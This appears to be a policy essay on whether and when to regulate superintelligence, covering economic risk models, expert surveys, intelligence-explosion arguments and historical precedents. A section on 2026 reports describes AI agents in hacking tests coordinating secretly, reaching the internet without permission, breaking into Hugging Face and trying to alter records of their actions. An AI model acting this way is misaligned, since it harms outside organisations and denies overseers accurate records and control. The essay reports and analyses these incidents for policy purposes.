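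Private companies adopt the technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A single tax on all uses of AI cannot correct the order. A regulator can do better with what Acemoglu and Lensman call a sandbox, in which less dangerous sectors may adopt when they choose and the most dangerous ones have to wait until a set date.

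The result depends on how people learn about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it becomes clearer with time, no matter how many sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly by using the technology, as Thierer believes, experiments in a few sectors may be better than waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman mention this possibility, and also that faster adoption can become the best choice if regulation prevents misuse. A good safety law might therefore speed up the spread of AI. Their model covers only the use of a technology, so it doesn't apply to a system that escapes before anyone has adopted it, as OpenAI's models did in July.

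### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The household in that model lives forever, so delay reduces its income but nobody dies waiting for a cure. The Stanford economist Jones (2023) included both extinction and longer lives in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He begins with a simple case in which AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a yearly chance of extinction.

Economists estimate the value of a year of life from the risks people accept for money. For Americans it is about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, the expected loss is therefore 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should stop immediately. Even at 1% it should stop eventually, because people value their lives more as they grow richer. Once a year of life is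 worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss equals the gain, and another year of growth is no longer worth the risk.

How long people should use AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal, which Jones measures with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. With 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with 3 it adds a quarter as much. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, people with a coefficient of 1 should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer and bring a 33% chance of extinction. People with a coefficient of 2 should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk of extinction. Jones says he made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

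In his fuller model, society decides once whether to use AI, and extinction happens either immediately or never. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
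| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because satisfaction has an upper limit. Longer lives justify much more risk, since they directly offset the risk of death. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With a coefficient of 2 and unlimited consumption, giving future generations more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't prolong life, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does. Critics of precaution therefore have a much stronger case when they argue from medicine than when they argue from growth.

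Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which a pause would offer. If AI would halve the death rate, as he assumes, each year's delay would lose the lives of roughly 0.5% of the population. If we count only the lives of people now alive, and not extra income, a one-year pause is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point, and a ten-year pause when it reduces it by more than about five points. A five-point reduction is demanding if the chance is 5% to begin with, but not if it is 20%. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk.

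Bostrom goes further in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. That plan would rule out a long ban on development, but it fits well with a law requiring approval before release. In an online version of the paper, Bostrom stresses that a complete judgment would have to include other important factors.

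In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) points out that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's national income per head. If the money removed the risk entirely, this would justify spending about 5% of national income a year for twenty years. In most of the cases Jones models, it is worth spending at least 1% a year even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's income during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Legislators could use these figures as a rough budget for *c*, but only for a law that reduces the risk as effectively as the spending would.

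### Companies that asked for rules

Some AI companies have asked for binding rules, though all of them might be expected to oppose regulation if the rules were as harmful as Thierer fears. Broughel notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman called for oversight of the most powerful AI in 2023, and that Microsoft published a five-point plan for regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, before Governor Newsom signed it.

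This is weak evidence that rules do society little harm, because a company's support shows only that it can tolerate the rule. SB 53 mostly requires documents of a kind that Anthropic was already publishing. Large companies can also gain from rules that burden their rivals, and Broughel warns that such companies have often captured the agencies meant to regulate them. Support from an employee such as Cerón Uribe, the OpenAI researcher who backs the American ban, is stronger evidence, because the ban would end some of his employer's work.

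Safety rules can also increase an industry's sales. In the early 1880s Germany, France and other European countries banned American pork because they feared trichinosis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Congress passed meat inspection laws in 1890 and 1891, and Germany lifted its ban later in 1891, partly because of the inspections and partly because the two governments made a deal over sugar duties. Independent tests might likewise persuade a cautious hospital or bank to buy AI that it would otherwise avoid. They would do less to increase sales of general chatbots, which already have hundreds of millions of users. A ban on superintelligence would not bring this benefit, because there would be no legal product to sell.

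### Slowing all AI and forbidding one kind

Halting all AI development would mean losing every future benefit it could bring, from better software to new medicines, whereas banning superintelligence would mean losing only what superintelligence could add to the benefits of other AI. Critics who consider superintelligence a fantasy can't also claim that banning it would sacrifice major benefits, unless, like Raus, they think the ban would restrict other AI too.

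*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) models a choice between two competing lines of research. It finds that the best form of regulation depends on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefits, and that liability after the event does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. This supports Thierer's argument for harms that a court could make the company pay for.

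Under Jones's formula, whether a ban on superintelligence is worth having depends heavily on its scope. Suppose that superintelligence would bring 10% growth and that people have a risk coefficient of 2. If only superintelligence could halve the death rate, a ban that removed all the danger would be worth having only if the chance of extinction were above 29%. If ordinary AI could do this too, superintelligence would add only the growth, and the threshold would fall to about 4%. A ban that also blocked the ordinary medical AI would bring the threshold back up to 29%. The British draft could raise its threshold in the same way, because its precursor rules might restrict trading software and vehicle design as well as steps towards superintelligence.

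## How strong the evidence of danger is, and whether warning will come in time

A legislature can use Jones's thresholds, such as 4% or 29%, only if it has some idea of how likely a catastrophe is. The most direct evidence so far comes from 2026, when AI systems under test broke into other organisations' computers. These break-ins are good evidence that companies can fail to contain their own systems, but much weaker evidence that an AI system could overpower a country.

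### The break-ins of 2026

In July OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It set about 1,200 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) to work separately, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Instead the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models were running with reduced safeguards and also compromised part of the company's own research network.

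OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July and hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its account. Hugging Face published its own account. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then wrote a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says the behaviour emerged more than two months earlier, as CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported, so the public depends mainly on the company for information about those earlier weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

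Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents, according to Mondaq. Anthropic's report, which Chan and colleagues cite, covers three real-world incidents in its hacking tests. The British government's AI Security Institute published a report in August on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in cyber testing, so the problem extends beyond one careless company.

OpenAI said its models had no malicious intent and were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face thought the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". This is somewhat reassuring, but a system that tampers with its own records is hard to supervise whatever its motive. The testers had also asked for hacking, so the incident is weaker evidence of how models behave when writing emails or software. OpenAI still had the models and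 could study them, so it had not lost control in the strict sense. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic fears extinction within a decade but calls the risk from present models "low", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

In January a House of Lords Library briefing reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, though some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the necessary abilities. Six months later, AI systems could undermine a company's control over its own tests, though they may still be unable to undermine society's control over AI.

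How much the July break-in should change an estimate of the danger depends on how likely it would have been if AI were not heading for catastrophe. Suppose a legislator puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and thinks a break-in like this had a 90% chance of happening in a world heading for one. If it also had a 60% chance in a safe world, because companies were testing hackers with the safeguards turned down, her estimate should rise only to about 7%. If it had a 10% chance in a safe world, her estimate should rise to about 32%. People who saw the incident as a minor accident and people who saw it as a grave warning may have disagreed mostly about how likely it was in a safe world.

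### Expert estimates

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers similar questions since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, but researchers had answered in December 2024, long before the break-ins. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues and analysed 1,580 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the previous round's wording of the main question, which was about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question therefore also covers outcomes in which everyone survives.

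The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The experts answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, also before the break-ins. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey that asked 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects figures given by individual researchers.

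| Who, and when they answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | Median 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
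| The same panel | The same, by 2100 | Median 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, 2025–2030 | Above 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction, no date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI, September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Reportedly 70% |

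Some of these answers are hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks in the late 2025 study were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the true figure would be lower. But the median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply only about a 16% chance by 2031 of a much smaller disaster, one that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Both groups were experts, and the studies took place within about eight months of each other.

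The wording of survey questions also has a large effect on the answers. In the AI Impacts survey, the median year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the answer was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' complaint that the way the previous round asked about extinction exaggerated the danger. Portfolio reported that in a separate study of over 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in response to an open-ended question. A researcher could still put that risk at 10%, since someone may worry more about a harm that is already happening.

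The survey may also leave out many of the people who know most. According to the survey paper, it probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, who now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no record of successful predictions about human-level AI by which to judge them. A quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. The commentator Hanania concludes from this, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field cannot agree on anything. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

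Many of the figures are also unsuitable for the break-even condition, which needs the chance of harm without the law. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave low numbers because they expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules first. A legislator who cites such a number as a reason not to act is relying on the kind of rules she opposes. Williams avoids this problem by stating the condition his figure assumes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) does the same, using 75% for development at full speed and 25% for a cautious alternative, but both figures come from forecasting groups that are much more pessimistic than most researchers.

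Even so, the estimates help rule out some positions. In the earlier example, a law that halves the risk of a permanent loss is worth its cost if that risk is at least 0.4%, while a law that removes only 1% of the risk is worth its cost if the risk is at least 20%. The median researcher's estimate of 10% would therefore justify the first law but not the second. To reject the first law, an opponent has to argue that the median estimate is at least 25 times too high or, more easily, that the law would cost more or work less well than the example assumes.

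### How fast the danger could grow

Whether a government can safely wait depends partly on whether AI could start improving much faster than it does now. Chan and colleagues examine the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and years of progress take months or less. Chan's coauthors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

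Their argument depends on the returns to research effort, a number called *r* (unrelated to the *r* in the break-even condition). It measures roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so after full automation each improvement adds to the workforce that makes the next one. But new ideas also become harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the second effect is stronger and progress slows. If it is above 1, progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed it, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

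Several things could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause one. Some tasks may resist automation. Training a leading model can take three months or more, regardless of how many AI researchers there are. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Citing *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), they judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary threshold but are probably approaching it.

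Other researchers doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen at all. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists critics who think that predictions of runaway growth rest on weak premises, or that diminishing returns and physical limits would stop it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found them divided over whether an explosion is possible. Of 103 researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in early October, after the break-ins, 52% thought that AI would need a fundamental breakthrough to match a well-trained human across a wide range of tasks. But 30% of those polled thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 8% thought it not at all plausible, according to Playtech's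 *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

Sceptics have good reason to doubt the estimates of *r*, which use little data and describe a fully automated laboratory that nobody has seen. The trend towards automating AI research is harder for them to dismiss. Anthropic says the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The company made this measurement itself and benefits from appearing to be ahead. A sceptic could reasonably ask for an outside audit, which would require a law or the companies' consent.

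### What governments did after July

People who would rather wait usually assume that legislatures will act once the danger is plain. The July break-in partly tested this assumption, because it was widely publicised, the company had admitted it, and voters wanted action. In a September poll by Data for Progress, 68% of likely American voters supported the Sanders-Casar proposal. Інше ТВ reported that between 45% and 51% of adults in six Western countries favoured a pause on more powerful AI.

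| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced in the US House | None unless Congress passes it by early January |
| September | Sobel's bill introduced in Britain | None; the government opposes a ban |
| September | European Commission president invites AI companies to talks on pacing development | None |
| 19 September | President Trump announces plans for an AI force | None by itself |
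| 23 September | Sanders-Casar bill introduced | None; still in committee in November |
| 29 September | White House accord with six technology companies | Voluntary |
| 30 September | US regulator confirms an inquiry into AI companies | Could lead to enforcement under existing law |

Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord came quickly, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but no court can enforce it. According to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry began before the disclosure, so it can't count as a response. The text of the Kill Switch Act also predates the disclosure. In Europe, Ursula von der Leyen argued that if the people developing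 the technology are clear about the danger, "we should be too", according to *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026).

In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill. The government rejected a kill switch. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. Mondaq expects no comprehensive government bill before late 2027, though Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models.

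The laws now in force were written before July, including California's transparency law and the European rules that have let the Commission restrict general-purpose models since August. The US government also moved quickly in June, using existing export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Officials acted fastest where they already had legal power, which favours granting at least some powers in advance.

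The fifteen weeks between OpenAI's disclosure and the American elections were a short time for any legislature to pass a major law. The break-in killed nobody, and a modest response to a modest harm isn't a failure. Nobody yet knows how Congress would react to an AI disaster with thousands of victims. But the autumn's events do undermine the idea that a near miss is enough to produce binding law within a few months.

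Governments may also not see the evidence. Mondaq reports that Anthropic recently decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the British institute for testing before release. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what to report. A government that relies on companies to volunteer bad news could miss a warning that company engineers had already noticed, as OpenAI's engineers had in the weeks before July.

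### When waiting is the better policy

By waiting, the country may avoid paying for a law it doesn't need. The earlier law costs 2 and halves the risk of a permanent loss of 1,000, so passing it now is worth 500*p* − 2. If the legislature waits, the law helps only if a warning comes and the legislature acts in time. Suppose this happens in 40% of the cases that would end in catastrophe, and the legislature has a 5% chance of ever passing the law, including after false alarms. Waiting is then worth 200*p* − 0.1, and acting now is better if *p* is above about 0.6%. If the figure were 90% instead of 40%, acting now would be better only if *p* were above 3.8%.

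The median researcher's 10% is above both thresholds. The expert panel's 2% by 2100 for slow progress falls between them, so the reliability of warnings could decide the matter for someone who expects slow progress. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of a disaster by 2050 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a one in four chance that such a disaster, if it happens, will happen by 2031. A warning of that kind by 2031 is therefore unlikely, at about 16%. The panel also gave only a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would block an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI may, by the middle of that year, be completing research projects that take people months.

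They recommend preparing rules in advance and activating them as evidence appears, because an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary lawmaking. This approach would suit someone with a middling estimate of *p* better than a permanent ban or no law. Legislators would still have to decide now what evidence would activate the rules.

The case for acting sooner would be much stronger if a system kept running outside its developer's control after people had tried to shut it down, or if a model broke into other organisations' systems during ordinary work rather than a hacking test. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as already seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and either event would make his view hard to dismiss. Independent measurements showing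 that progress speeds up in step with automation would also strengthen the case, because faster progress would shorten the time between a warning and the harm.

The strongest evidence for the sceptics would be if AI did most of the research at the leading companies for a year or two and progress barely accelerated. Computing power or some other bottleneck would then probably be holding progress back, and legislators would have longer to learn. A year of audited tests without an escape would also help the sceptics' case, as would a binding law passed within months of the next serious incident, because it would show that a legislature can act on a warning in time.

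## What happened to earlier laws passed in advance

Legislators have passed many laws to prevent harms that had not yet occurred, and some of these laws are now old enough to judge. European governments, for example, banned human cloning before anyone had cloned a person. The table compares five such laws.

| Law | What people knew at the time | Did it hold? | Did legislators revise it? | What did it cost? |
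|---|---|---|---|---|
| European treaty against human cloning, 1998 | Scientists had cloned mammals but no human | No confirmed cloned birth | No | Little, since it allowed cell research |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Two portable weapons were close to sale | No confirmed use in war | States later extended it to civil wars | Little, since other lasers stayed legal |
| European rules on genetically modified crops, from 1990 | No such crop was on sale in Europe | Yes, farmers grow very few | Relaxed in 2026 for simpler gene edits | Disputed, but probably the most of the five |
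| Right not to be judged by a machine alone, from 1978 | Computers held files but decided little | Mostly on paper | Rewritten in 1995 and 2016 | Little, since a human can approve the result |
| EU AI Act, proposed in 2021 | ChatGPT did not exist | Partly, since some duties do not yet apply | Yes, before and after adoption | Too early to measure |

### Human cloning and blinding lasers

The Council of Europe, a human rights body that most European countries belong to, opened its cloning treaty, the *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), for signature in January 1998, less than a year after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. The preamble mentions two techniques that had worked in mammals, splitting an embryo and nuclear transfer, which puts the nucleus of one cell into an egg. The drafters kept the ban narrow. The treaty's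 *Explanatory Report* separates cloning people from cloning cells, which it treats as fully acceptable, and from work on embryonic cells, which it leaves to another treaty.

Britain did not sign the treaty. In 1999 Baroness Hayman, a junior health minister, told the UK Parliament that British law and practice already reflected its principles. But in November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the 1990 act on embryo research did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete" and cloning by nuclear transfer involves no fertilisation. Parliament banned reproductive cloning less than three weeks later. In 2003 the country's highest court ruled that the 1990 act had covered cloned embryos all along. The outdated definition did no lasting damage, because almost everyone in Parliament agreed on the aim and no company had a cloning business to defend.

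When Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring blinding lasers illegal in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). The International Committee of the Red Cross, where Doswald-Beck worked, then held four meetings of experts on whether armies would build the weapons and how the weapons would affect people. Opponents of a ban argued that being blinded was better than being killed.

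Two laser weapons changed governments' minds. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. In January the United States had been the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose a ban. By September, after a report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and letters from members of Congress, the Pentagon had reversed its position. In October the United States and 43 other countries approved the ban (Arkin 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*).

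*New Blog post*, from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, summarises an argument, consistent with this history, that the best chance to control a weapon comes when a battle-ready version is about to appear. Waiting until then was fairly safe for laser weapons, because a few early uses would have been terrible for the victims but would not have stopped governments from banning the weapons afterwards. A legislature that waited until superintelligence was about to appear might not get a second chance.

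The protocol was a compromise. It bans weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if they have other functions, but exempts blindness that soldiers cause incidentally while using lasers for other military purposes. It does not ban production, partly because opponents said a production ban would require verification. The Federation of American Scientists points out that it also has no inspections and no limit on stockpiles. Negotiators defined blindness by an eye-chart score, although specialists had told them this measure was poorly suited to laser injuries.

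According to Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, no country had ever used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. The US Army cancelled its rifle laser, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn its product. By July 2024 the protocol banning these weapons had 110 member states, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Armies gave up little, because they could still use lasers to aim, to dazzle people temporarily and even to kill them. Crootof calls the distinction between blinding people and killing them "morally bizarre".

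### Wording that outlasts a technology

Weapons law also includes a ban that failed because its wording was too specific. In 1899, before anyone had developed gas shells, several states agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, which the ban did not cover because cylinders are not projectiles. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 used broader wording, banning the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of all analogous materials.

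Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that general wording of this kind survives new inventions better than either precise or vague wording. A general term covers a wide category, as "vehicle" clearly includes both vans and bicycles. A vague term has unclear edges, so people can disagree about whether a van is a "large vehicle".

Canfil tested the idea on 450 legal professionals, who each wrote an advisory brief on whether a treaty allowed a hypothetical new technology. He randomly varied the wording of the treaty, the novelty of the technology and whether the client government wanted permission to use it. General wording led the lawyers towards the same restrictive reading, even when the technology was unprecedented and the client wanted permission. The trial measured only the lawyers' advice, which a government can ignore.

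Canfil's historical cases suggest that governments sometimes listen. The United States used a new, stronger tear gas in Vietnam and called it humane because its purpose was not to kill. But the 1925 protocol made no exception for non-lethal gases. President Nixon's officials concluded in 1969 that most legal opinion probably favoured the restrictive reading, and President Ford later renounced the use of tear gas in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is far more detailed, at over 200 pages. Canfil says adding the novichok nerve agents to it took a formal amendment, which needed the support of their inventor, Russia.

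On this evidence, the superintelligence bills rely too much on wording that ages badly, both precise (the threshold of 10^25 operations) and vague ("across most domains").

### Genetically modified crops

The European Community adopted its first rules on releasing genetically modified organisms in 1990, four years before the first genetically modified tomato went on sale in America. Anyone who wants to sell or grow such a crop commercially has to get approval first. The rules kept the technology out of most European fields. The EU approved no new products between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers have since grown few genetically modified crops except one insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

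The definition was general, much as Canfil recommends. The 2001 directive that replaced the first rules covers organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that this included crops made with newer gene-editing tools, although ordinary breeding could produce some of the same changes. The drawback of general wording is that it covers harmless new techniques as readily as dangerous ones.

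On 17 June 2026, the European Parliament approved a new regulation that treats plants much like conventional crops if ordinary breeding could have achieved the same genetic changes (ISAAA, *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*, 2026). Plants with more extensive changes will stay under the older rules. The regulation applies two years after it comes into force (Agriland, *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*), so breeders will have waited a decade since the court's ruling.

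Critics see the whole episode as a loss of benefits. Their best-known example, golden rice, is doubtful because it also had poor yields in field trials. Their case is stronger for gene-edited crops, since Parliament has in effect accepted that the full approval process was unnecessary for the simpler ones. The approved crops have not proved more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones, and European livestock have eaten imported genetically modified soya for decades.

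Some people also objected to the power of seed companies or simply did not want genetically modified crops, and no feeding trial could answer those objections. A superintelligence ban could likewise last after the evidence of danger had weakened, because many of its supporters also dislike the idea of machines surpassing people.

### The right not to be judged by a machine alone

France's 1978 data protection law forbade courts to base a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile. Government offices and businesses could use such a profile but could not rely on it alone. Few computers were making such decisions at the time.

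Kayser-Bril writes in *France*, a chapter for the research group AlgorithmWatch, that the police felt only loosely bound by the 1978 law. A parliamentary review in 2011 found that over a quarter of police databases lacked the legal authorisation the law required. The state later legalised them. The problem was weak enforcement, which a better prediction in 1978 would not have solved.

The EU copied the French rule into a directive in 1995 and then into Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, found that authorities had "only scarcely" enforced the right before the GDPR, and that cases began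 to increase after 2018.

The word "solely" helps to explain why. If a clerk confirms a computer's refusal of a loan, the lender can say that a human decided. The EU's highest court first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, 45 years after the French law. It ruled that a credit agency's score could itself be the automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Britain, by contrast, loosened its rules with a 2025 act that allows most automated decisions as long as people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene.

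This law has imposed little burden and, for most of its existence, has had little effect. But it gave courts a rule they could apply once automated decisions became common, and without it, Europeans who object to an algorithm's decision today might have no legal right to invoke. The laws that reserve decisions for humans will probably follow the same course unless they make someone responsible for checking that the human actually decides.

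### The EU AI Act

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 classified AI systems by use, so general-purpose models did not fit any category. Legislators began discussing this gap before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but they wrote the duties on general-purpose models afterwards and adopted the act in June 2024.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments known as the omnibus. The omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. According to the National Law Review, the duties for systems used in areas such as employment, education and policing now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

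Critics conclude that the EU wrote the act too early, because its list of uses was out of date before it passed. By late 2027, the high-risk duties will have been in preparation for more than six years without protecting anyone. Companies that gambled on a delay also gained an advantage over those that prepared on time, which spent money sooner than they needed to.

Defenders answer that lawmakers corrected the faulty parts before they could do much harm. The omnibus took eight months from proposal to law. It eased duties but also added bans, including one on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The *National Law Review* warns companies that it would be "a mistake" to see the omnibus as a broad pause on regulation. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

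Starting early saved time. The EU's AI Act took 38 months from proposal to adoption, so if the Commission had waited for ChatGPT and then needed just as long, the act would not have been adopted until early 2026, about 19 months later than it was. But legislators could add general-purpose models so quickly only because the bill was still open, so their speed is weak evidence that they could expand a finished law as fast. The omnibus, which amended the finished act, is better evidence, although most of it gave companies more time, which they rarely oppose.

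The critics are right that listing uses in advance is a flawed method, but the EU could repair it, as the defenders argue. Neither side can yet cite results from the high-risk rules, because no company has had to follow them.

### How far superintelligence resembles the successful cases

In 2015 Human Rights Watch presented the laser ban as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. Crootof disagreed. Drawing on her own research and a similar study by Sean Watts, she listed twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, and thought that only one of them, public campaigning, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. A narrow scope, little existing industry, wide moral agreement and easy detection separate the cloning and laser bans from the other laws in the table. Most of these conditions are close to Crootof's.

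The cloning treaty lasted partly because it did not ban cloning for research. When some governments tried to ban that too at the United Nations, the talks ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration. A ban on superintelligence itself would be fairly narrow, but the rules on precursors would not be, and its supporters cannot simply drop them. The laser protocol could exempt accidental blinding, but a similar exemption for superintelligence would defeat the ban, because a company might build it by accident while trying to make a better AI programmer.

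No industry sells superintelligence yet, but the most valuable AI companies are working towards it. Bans on technology that looks useful tend to fail as the technology improves. In 1899 states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, because balloons were then too inaccurate to be much use. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy were ahead in aviation and opposed renewing the ban, and in 1911 Italy carried out the first bombing from an aeroplane. The Pentagon could give up blinding lasers because it had other ways to win, but a government that thinks superintelligence would decide the next war would be giving up much more.

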